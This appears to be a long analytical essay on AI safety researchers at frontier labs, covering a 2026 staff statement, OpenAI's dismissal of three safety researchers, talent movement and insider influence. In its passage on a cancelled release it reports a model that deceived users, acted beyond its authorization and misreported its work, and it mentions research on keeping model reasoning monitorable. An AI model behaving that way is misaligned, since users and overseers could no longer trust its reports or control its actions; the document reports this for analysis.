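The statement had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July, and its website has since listed 1,171, though Mowshowitz counted 1,224. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, puts the number of signatories who worked at OpenAI at 394. Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief AI scientist and Google's vice president for AI safety also signed.

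The statement and the letter that helped to return Altman are both mass appeals by AI staff, but they have little else in common.

| | November 2023 letter | July 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | OpenAI's board | The US government |
| Request | The directors' resignation and the return of Altman and Brockman | Help in creating ways to slow AI development |
| Threat | Staff might leave for Microsoft | None |
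| Companies affected | OpenAI | Potentially every leading developer |
| Time needed | Days | Unknown, and dependent on governments |

The staff who signed in 2023 took competition between companies for granted and used it as a threat, while the 2026 signatories wanted to reduce that competition. If governments could make every leading company slow down together, safety staff would have less reason to fear what a less careful competitor might do with their colleagues' help. In the lesser-evil argument, this would shrink *D*, the extra harm expected from the feared alternative, and so weaken the reason for supporting a leader they distrust.

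People could also sign without trusting a leader. A researcher who thinks a chief executive is dishonest has an extra reason to want outside limits, because the company's promises are less reliable. In 2023, by contrast, signatories who wanted to save OpenAI had to ask for Altman's return, whatever they thought of him.

The 2026 statement drew barely half as many signatures from OpenAI as the 2023 letter, although the company was much larger by then. Staff may have cared at least as much about safety as about Altman but felt less pressure to sign, since in 2023 they believed the company might collapse within days, with their jobs and shares at stake, and they faced no such emergency in 2026.

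### Whether it counts as dissent if the leaders sign too

Signing a statement that the chief executive has also signed is poor evidence of independence. Since Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the statement, their employees risked very little by signing it. The companies did not give up much either, since they asked a government to create new tools and promised no restraint in the meantime. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but wrote that he would also like the companies to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. A company that ignores his suggestion can still cite the statement as proof of its good intentions.

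The leaders' support made the statement more useful for lobbying. Nanda had expected warnings from a few researchers to achieve little while chief executives said nothing similar. Now a chief executive had joined more than a thousand employees in asking for a way to slow down, and officials would find it hard to dismiss them all as a disgruntled minority. Staff can also quote the statement back to Amodei or Pachocki if either later opposes a workable plan for slowing down. A joint appeal by staff and management may achieve more than dissent would, but it is almost no evidence of how an employee would act if staff and management disagreed.

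Some signatories went further than the joint text in the 76 personal comments published with it. Gao called the competition between companies a "deadly race" and wrote that nobody in it was willing to stop alone. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI at OpenAI, worried that safeguards might not keep up with development and that the margin for error would become "increasingly small". Both gave their names and their employer's. But they described a predicament that all the companies share, and they accused nobody at OpenAI of making it worse. Korbak came closer to open dissent from an employer in September, when he said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did.

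### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had "parted ways with three individuals" after an investigation. It did not name them, but The Wall Street Journal identified them as Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni studied monitorability, the ability to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Both had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, for that investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing", which the July signatories used.

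#### The researchers' account

On 8 October the three published their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. There and in separate posts, they gave a different explanation for each dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, because of the way he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and a security guard walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
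- Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied it. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. By his account, board members and executives knew of this work, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
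- Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for reading an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not do so. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of an article in The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that they had no motive to leak the story because it undermined their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. Rumours inside OpenAI also linked them to the sharing of a board-level memo, but they said nobody had raised this with them.

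In their joint letter, the three describe a confusing change in what OpenAI permits and warn that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Balesni went further on X, calling the dismissals "pretextual" and saying that OpenAI had punished the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It wrote on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

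The company also released an internal memo in which a research leader praised the three researchers' contributions to safety. The leader wrote that OpenAI had always encouraged employees to raise concerns and did not fire them for it. The memo endorsed the letter's recommendations to bring in the independent safety auditors Altman had promised in September, keep advanced models monitorable, and protect open discussion with outside researchers.

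OpenAI did not tell reporters which policies the three had broken or what information they had mishandled. METR declined to comment. By 11 October no outside review had checked either account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

#### What the dispute turns on

The accounts overlap more than their angry tone suggests. Balesni accepts that he shared material with outsiders, and Wang accepts that she opened a sensitive email. They disagree with OpenAI about whether they had permission and how serious any breach was. OpenAI describes its policies as clear, while the researchers say people were still working out the rules for the Hugging Face investigation during it. Both could be partly right, since a general ban on sharing secrets can be clear and still leave an employee unsure how much to disclose to an auditor the company has invited in. The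 dated policies and the messages would resolve much of this, but OpenAI has not published them.

OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little, such as protecting the privacy of the people involved or avoiding a lawsuit, but this leaves outsiders with only a general accusation to weigh against the researchers' detailed denials. The researchers also have an interest in presenting their conduct favourably, and when they say they acted within the norms of the time, they are partly describing what they believed.

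OpenAI probably did not dismiss them merely for voicing alarm about AI, since hundreds of its employees, including its chief scientist, had signed the July statement. It is harder to rule out that managers tolerated alarming opinions but not close contact with outsiders who could check the company's claims. Korbak's and Balesni's descriptions of their exit meetings support this suspicion. Wang's does not, unless the email was an excuse. She suggests it was when she says that the reasons they received do not add up.

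OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Both had worked on safety, and Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In 2025, Nanda said he thought the Aschenbrenner case had gone badly for OpenAI and hoped the company had learned from it. He was not very worried about dismissals in general, because a company that dismissed someone for speaking out would risk creating a martyr. Another participant predicted that no company would dismiss several employees soon after they posted their honest views on AI risk, because the news would be too damaging.

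Those events did follow one another in October 2026, although OpenAI denies that the posts led to the dismissals. If the denial is true, the case doesn't refute the prediction. It still counts against Nanda's confidence that safety researchers who speak out have little reason to fear losing their jobs. Employees who cannot find out what their colleagues did wrong have to guess which of their own habits could get them fired, and the cautious ones may stop talking to outside evaluators. Wang told those who remained that they "could be next, without being told why". That fear could silence people even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

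Hubinger's kind of dissent avoids most of this danger because it reveals no secrets. He gave only a personal estimate and an opinion about Anthropic's progress. The public could learn more from the evidence behind such opinions, such as test results or incident records, but that evidence usually belongs to the company. An employee who shares it with an outside evaluator depends on managers agreeing, both then and later, that sharing it was part of the job. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Until it does, researchers who want to keep their jobs would be wise to get written permission before sending an evaluator anything.

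## Would people and work move to a less careful company?

Backing a distrusted leader to keep staff from moving to a less careful competitor makes sense only if many of them would otherwise move and would do more damage there than by staying. An example with invented figures shows how easily the answer can change.

Suppose a board has dismissed the head of an AI company, and the staff are deciding whether to call for the leader's return. Let *c* be the chance that the company breaks up if the leader stays out, and *q* the share of its researchers who would then join the less careful competitor. Let *D* be the added risk of catastrophe if all of them joined it, and *G* the added risk from a leader who returns with weaker oversight. Supporting the leader is better only if

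*c* × *q* × *D* > *G*.

If *c* is 0.6, *q* is 0.5, *D* is 2 percentage points and *G* is 0.5 of a percentage point, the left side is 0.6 of a percentage point. That is more than *G*, so support is the better choice. If *q* is 0.3 instead, the left side falls to 0.36 and refusal is better. The two sides balance when about 42% of the researchers would join the competitor. So two colleagues who agree about everything else could make opposite choices because one expects half the researchers to go there and the other expects a third.

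One employee rarely decides whether a leader returns. Let *p* be the chance that a single signature settles it, and *N* the cost of lending one's name to the leader, measured in the same units of risk. An individual should sign only if

*p* × (*c* × *q* × *D* − *G*) > *N*.

If half the researchers would join the competitor, the part in brackets is 0.1 of a percentage point. If *p* is one in a thousand, signing lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a million. But lending one's name does harm *N* whether or not the signature matters, for example by reassuring regulators who ought to be worried. If only 30% would join the competitor, the part in brackets is negative, and signing is a mistake even if *N* is zero.

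Both formulas leave out the researchers who would move to a more careful company. Suppose 30% of all the researchers would do so, and that the risk would fall by 1 percentage point if everyone did. The expected harm of a break-up is then 0.6 × (0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1), or 0.42. Refusal is now the better choice, even though half the staff would still join the less careful competitor.

### Where departing safety staff have gone

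The best-known safety staff to leave OpenAI have mostly gone to Anthropic or to new companies. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and started Anthropic the next year because of concerns about safety. Their group was small, with seven founders, or eleven people by Gizmodo's wider count.

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both joined Anthropic in 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. In a post that Fortune (2024) quoted, Leike said he would "continue the superalignment mission" with a new team. Its subjects included scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Schulman left after about six months for Thinking Machines, the start-up that Murati founded. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, and Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for very powerful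 AI, left for nonprofit policy work.

More people have since moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress, joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Chang (2026) noted in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI employees had joined Anthropic by July.

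Some have gone the other way. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, according to Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026). Someone who leaves a safety job also may not go to another one. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left in 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines. In summer 2026 she announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines, and days later The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems (Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026).

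These people are a poor guide to what a whole workforce would do. They left one at a time, often because they were worried about safety, and they were famous enough to choose their next employer. In November 2023, the fear was that hundreds of people, most of whom did not work on safety, would follow a leader to a company that had promised to hire them all.

The cases show that bringing back a leader may only delay the loss of safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people had once worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 were left by August. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing", and he thought people were giving up individually. He had considered leaving before the crisis, but said that the removal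 of three safety-minded directors had "sealed the deal".

Kokotajlo had no inside knowledge of the board's dealings and could not speak for everyone who left. If he is roughly right, Altman's return kept OpenAI's safety staff from leaving in a single week, but nearly half of them left over the following months. Somebody who signed the letter to keep the team together should count those losses as part of *G*. Some of their work continued because some of those who stayed moved to other teams and kept working on similar projects. But OpenAI kept losing senior people. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving as the company merged safety with research.

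### How to tell which company is more careful

Whether a move to Anthropic or Meta makes the world safer depends on how careful each company is, and employees usually know only their own employer well. The broadest current comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including how they test models, what their safety rules require and how they treat whistleblowers, with an A worth 4 points.

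| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The last column covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI, including loss of human control, which is what worries many safety staff most. The experts rated Anthropic and OpenAI equally on it. A researcher who moves from one to the other may be going to a more open company with better rules, but the grades give little reason to think its plans for superintelligence are sounder. The gap between OpenAI and Meta or xAI is much wider.

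The grades are based mainly on what companies publish and on their answers to a survey, and the institute cannot verify those answers. It also acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure. That is a serious gap, since culture was David Robinson's main complaint about OpenAI when he resigned. A company can earn a better grade by publishing a policy, even if its staff ignore it under pressure. Companies also get credit for answering the survey, which xAI did not do this time.

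Positions can also change quickly. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The experts considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so they did not account for the Hugging Face attack that summer.

Other rankings are only partly independent of the Future of Life Institute's. SaferAI, a nonprofit, grades companies' published safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch, a project that ran until September 2025, assessed their wider practices. The institute uses SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence, and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. If all three rank a company highly, they may be relying on the same documents.

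None of this would have helped much in November 2023. The Future of Life Institute published its first index a year later, and even the current one leaves out Microsoft, where OpenAI's staff were threatening to go. It also leaves out Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Someone who believed Microsoft was less careful than OpenAI had to rely on impressions and a few reported incidents.

A low grade is also not enough to work out how large *D* is. A careless company with weak models may be less dangerous than a fairly careful one with the strongest models in the world. Who moves also matters. A hundred engineers who are good at making models more capable could add a lot of danger at a careless company, while ten safety researchers might reduce it. The grades can help rank companies, but anyone who uses the formula still has to guess how much risk a given move would add.

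### What recruitment data show

The best current figures cover research and engineering staff in general and do not separate out safety staff. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 of these staff at ten companies in August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 25% of the people who had left Google DeepMind over the preceding year, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%.

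These figures allow a rough check on the invented example. Anthropic and OpenAI both score higher than DeepMind, so at least 39% of the leavers went to companies that the experts consider more careful, although OpenAI's lead is small. Meta's score is clearly lower. If *q* were 21% and the other figures stayed the same, the left side of the first formula would be about 0.25, half of what is needed to justify supporting the leader. Supporting the leader would be justified only if more than half of the 40% who went elsewhere also joined a less careful competitor.

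But DeepMind was not breaking up, and its staff were choosing separately among many employers. In a crisis, *q* could be much higher if the dismissed leader can offer a job to everyone who follows.

Anthropic also did better in earlier figures. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired in the previous two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI.

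Most of these people may not have been looking for a more careful employer. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year, and a company growing that fast will hire many more people from its rivals than it loses to them. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues left partly because of low morale, large cash offers and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Any researchers who joined Anthropic partly for the money could leave for a company that offers more.

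Researchers seem to have moved to a less careful company in 2025. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between leading AI developers from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, mostly in June and July 2025, when it was spending heavily on a new superintelligence team. Meta hired all three people in OpenAI's Zurich office. The list is short and rough, and includes only moves that made the news. Still, Meta's hiring is the closest recent parallel to what some signatories feared in 2023, because a rich company with weaker safety practices made offers to many researchers at once and a good number accepted. In 2026, more of the reported moves were to OpenAI and Anthropic.

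A longer record suggests that it is hard to predict where people would go. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves by AI workers between 2010 and 2022. The top tenth of firms by AI hiring took 56% of the workers who moved in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But the most important firms in the network of these moves kept changing. In the United States, about 27% of them dropped out of the top group each year, compared with about 10% in other kinds of work.

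The records end just as ChatGPT appeared, so they don't cover the rise of today's leading companies. If the pattern still holds, most staff of a company that collapsed would go to a few large employers, but a signatory could easily be wrong about which ones.

### What a team loses when it moves

*D* also depends on whether researchers would be as productive after a move. The best evidence comes from other professions. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg and Nanda (2004) followed star analysts at investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Those who changed employers did worse immediately and were still doing worse five years later. The drop was largest for people who moved alone or went to a weaker bank. In the published version of the paper, analysts who moved with teammates, or to a bank with better resources, showed no significant decline.

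Studies of inventors also find that colleagues matter, though their estimates of how much vary. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, looked at American inventors whose collaborators had died young. Eight years after the death, the survivors' patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15%. The loss came mainly from close-knit teams, whose members had become more valuable to one another over time. *Filling the Gap*, a study of 845 such deaths in corporate research, found an imprecisely estimated drop of only about 4% over eight years.

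A bankruptcy is closer to what OpenAI's staff feared. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found that inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their company failed. But people who had worked together tended to move to the same new employer, and those who did became more productive.

If AI researchers are similar, scattering them would slow their work for years, while moving whole teams to a well-equipped company might hardly slow it. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to move together to Microsoft, which had plenty of computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they would have lost less than most teams that move. This makes the fear behind the letter more reasonable. It also shows a weakness in the formula, in which half the researchers carry half the danger. They could carry more than half if they moved as complete teams,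 or less if they arrived separately.

*OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) reports two predictions made at the time about what scattering OpenAI's staff would do. Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance at Georgetown University, said that if keeping the talent together was so valuable, splitting it up would slow innovation. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya expected that a failure would "scatter teams everywhere" and produce more competition. Both could be right, because breaking up a team may slow its members down for a few years and then leave the world with several serious competitors instead of one.

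### What Anthropic's founding did

OpenAI had already been through a small version of this when the Amodeis and their colleagues left. Their departure can look like a success for safety because a more careful company gained talented people, or like a failure because the race gained another competitor.

Some good evidence supports the favourable reading. Anthropic has the highest overall grade in the current index, and other companies adopted safety frameworks after it published its own. It also gave worried people at OpenAI somewhere else to go. Without Anthropic, Leike and Vallone might have had to choose between staying, joining a company they trusted less, and giving up access to the most advanced models.

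The unfavourable reading also has good evidence. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and by 2026 their company had built Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. According to the Future of Life Institute, it could write working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum discussion about Anthropic, includes the charge that the company's leaders quietly abandoned safety commitments and lobbied against strong regulation. On that view, people should treat Anthropic like any other company in the AI race.

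Competition can weaken the careful companies as well. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Each new company at the front gives the others another reason to add such a condition. Anthropic's founders may therefore have made several other companies less careful while making one more careful. They also left OpenAI with fewer people who would object.

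When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he also worried about how many safety researchers already worked there. They might come to think alike, hesitate to criticise the company, and all depend on one organisation making good decisions. He acknowledged that he was adding to this concentration, but joined because he believed the particular job suited him better at Anthropic than anywhere else.

Google and OpenAI were already building large models, so there would probably have been a race without Anthropic, though perhaps a slower one. Nobody can observe how that race would have gone. The evidence that Anthropic gave safety staff better options is much stronger than the evidence that it made the world safer overall.

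Anthropic's growth makes one fear from 2023 less convincing. Anthropic was far smaller then and probably could not have hired most of OpenAI's researchers. If OpenAI broke up now, Anthropic could take many more of them, so fewer would be likely to end up at a careless company. But that would also put more of the world's best AI researchers under one set of leaders, which is reassuring only to people who trust those leaders a good deal.

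## How much safety staff change from inside

Safety researchers may do some good by staying out of a less careful company, even if they change nothing at their own. Most who stay also hope to influence what their employer builds and when it releases it, which can make a job under a distrusted leader seem worthwhile. Events at OpenAI in 2026 gave this hope some support, but the company's treatment of two of its teams counts against it.

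### Policies that staff say they changed

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that a small group of elite researchers has been challenging executives and shaping policy at the leading AI companies. These researchers have power because they are scarce. Some have had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Many safety staff are easier to replace, so they may depend on famous colleagues who share their concerns.

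Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. The best-documented case is Illinois, where OpenAI had supported a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and employees expressed disappointment. Within weeks the company dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. It later backed a California bill on independent audits, though only at the last moment.

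Employees also objected to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. Yildirim (2026) noted in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had promised the group $50 million and had paid half. At a tense meeting in May 2026, staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the group.

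On 1 June, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a public statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026). In it, OpenAI wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group spoke for it. Four months later, news broke that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to make the second $25 million donation. Stan's headline, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026), was milder than Lovely's, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). Lovely drew on internal Slack messages and credited employees with his decision.

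The retreat was limited. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million, and in late October it was still spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given it another $50 million. With the second donation, these donors would have given $100 million instead of $75 million, so if staff pressure was decisive, it cut their total by a quarter.

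The June statement achieved less than it seemed to. One researcher was pleased to have something to show congressional staff, and another said he was happy that OpenAI had published it. But the company left out that Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC. Transformer also found that the director of an affiliated group had named OpenAI as one of his four funders and said that the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had given any money. Whether or not it had, staff welcomed the statement without knowing facts they would have wanted when judging it.

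According to Curi, researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a clash with senior officials earlier in the year. Curi does not name any term of the deal that they changed. Anthropic's leaders were already in dispute with the government, so staff may have made it harder for them to give way, which is easier than making them reverse course.

### Other explanations for the same changes

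OpenAI disputes that its researchers set its policy. A spokesperson told Curi that the company has "a lot of debate" and that this is good, but that its positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its technology and how fast that technology is advancing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the Hugging Face attack and other misbehaviour by the company's models as reasons for stronger standards across the industry.

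People close to the companies gave Curi a less flattering explanation. They said executives had adapted to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents. Once executives saw some regulation as inevitable, they tried to shape it in their favour instead of simply resisting it. OpenAI was also preparing to go public and would not have wanted a fight with its own scientists.

The order of events helps separate these explanations. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill before the Hugging Face attack in July, so the attack cannot explain the endorsement. Staff had complained only weeks earlier, which makes their influence plausible. But OpenAI also said that the Illinois bill and similar laws in New York and California could set the standard for federal law, so it may have backed a bill it found acceptable in the hope of avoiding worse ones. By the time of Brockman's decision, the attack,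 public criticism and the approaching election had all added to the pressure from staff, and nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them.

The employees who claim credit have an obvious reason to believe they matter, but their claim is more convincing because some of their opponents agree. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. The source may have been looking for someone to blame, but had no wish to flatter the researchers.

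Employees can also matter without being the main cause of a change. When an incident creates an opening, people inside who already have a proposal ready can use it. The signatories of the July statement used Jasmine Wang's term "pacing", which also became a heading in OpenAI's own policy paper. Her influence on the company's vocabulary did not stop OpenAI from dismissing her.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

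Withholding a product costs a company more than changing a political position. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

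Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026), Jain said the model was better than its predecessor in some respects but fell short on "scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

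This is the best recent evidence that safety staff can hold back a launch. The company gave up a finished product just before its annual developer conference. Safety staff probably designed the tests and wrote the standard. If so, much of their influence came from work they had done before anyone knew which model would fail, because executives find it harder to approve a failing model when they have already agreed what counts as failing.

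The case is weaker evidence that safety staff can win against the company's commercial interests. Customers do not want an assistant that deceives them about what it has done, so Astra's faults also made it a worse product. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult, which depends partly on what people will pay for. A harder test would be a model that customers would love and whose danger they would never notice. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

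OpenAI set the standard that Astra failed. Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London, said the decision was a reminder that technology companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations, and the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has not said that Astra failed this framework, but the clause about rivals shows how a company can lower a safety standard that it alone maintains.

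OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some of the company's internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. Staff have the most influence over these practices, but leaders can also withdraw them most easily. Staff therefore achieve something more lasting when they persuade their company to support a law than when they persuade it to adopt an internal rule.

OpenAI did tighten its rules in the same period. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice, so insiders had won the principle but did not yet have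 a binding procedure.

### The Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. At the time, the team had an unusually powerful defender in Sutskever, who led it with Jan Leike and sat on OpenAI's board.

Goldman (2024) noted in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that the promised computing power did not arrive. Jeremy Kahn had reported in Fortune that month that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and that its allocation never came close to 20%. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

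OpenAI's promise was hard to enforce because it set a total amount of computing power over four years, but no amount for each year. The team lasted about ten months. If the company had spread the computing power evenly, the team would have received only about a fifth of the total by then. Executives could say that the rest would come later, so a researcher who complained in early 2024 could point to refused requests but not to a missed deadline.

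OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024, under Josh Achiam, to help employees and the public understand its mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed the team and given its six or seven members other work. OpenAI made Achiam its "chief futurist" and described the change as routine reorganisation.

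Closing the Mission Alignment team matters less than closing Superalignment, because Mission Alignment didn't control models, tests or releases. Moving specialists into other groups can even help if they end up closer to the engineers who make decisions. But neither team could stop management from closing it. Superalignment lasted less than a year and Mission Alignment less than a year and a half, so someone who takes a job because of a team's mandate should expect it to end before the research is finished.

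Timing may explain some of the contrast with 2026. In 2024 the safety staff competed with product teams every day for chips, and few outsiders could see who got them. In 2026 the staff who objected to Brockman's donation asked for something that took no resources from the company, and journalists were watching. Insiders seem to do best when a concession takes few resources and is visible and popular outside the company. The small safeguards that Shlegeris hopes ten insiders could install would at least take far fewer resources than a fifth of a company's computing power.

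### How people lose influence while feeling that they keep it

Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that when people will suffer from an organisation's failures even after leaving, they find it harder to leave as things get worse, because they grow more convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst. An official who resigns from a government heading for war will still suffer the war, whereas a customer who stops buying a bad car no longer suffers from its faults.

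Hirschman's argument fits safety staff closely, since nobody can escape an AI catastrophe by changing employers. He even saw some value in officials who were too spineless to resign from a dangerous government, because a few sensible people would then still be inside when a disaster loomed. But people feel more reason to stay as the danger grows, whether or not they have any power to reduce it, so a researcher at a reckless company could feel more needed each year while achieving less.

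James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and came to doubt the policy on Vietnam. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he wrote that colleagues had tamed many of the government's doubters by making them feel at home.

George Ball, an undersecretary of state, became the official devil's advocate. As the war grew, his colleagues periodically invited him to argue against it. Ball presumably felt he had fought for what was right, and the others felt they had given the opposing view a fair hearing. The escalation continued. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted he enjoyed it when his superior called him "my favorite dove".

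Hirschman took up Thomson's account and added a reason why such dissent fails. Once everyone knows what the official dissenter will say, they can discount it in advance. The dissenter also has to behave as a member of the team, which means giving up the threat to resign in protest. An AI company that prides itself on internal debate could treat its worried researchers the same way without anyone acting in bad faith.

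Thomson's other explanation was the "effectiveness" trap. Officials thought their most valuable possession was their effectiveness, a mixture of training, style and connections. To protect it, they gave way on one issue so that they could be heard on a later one. Even rich and famous men near the end of their careers kept quiet for fear of losing access to power. Officials also avoided resigning because they thought they might still prevent a few bad things from inside.

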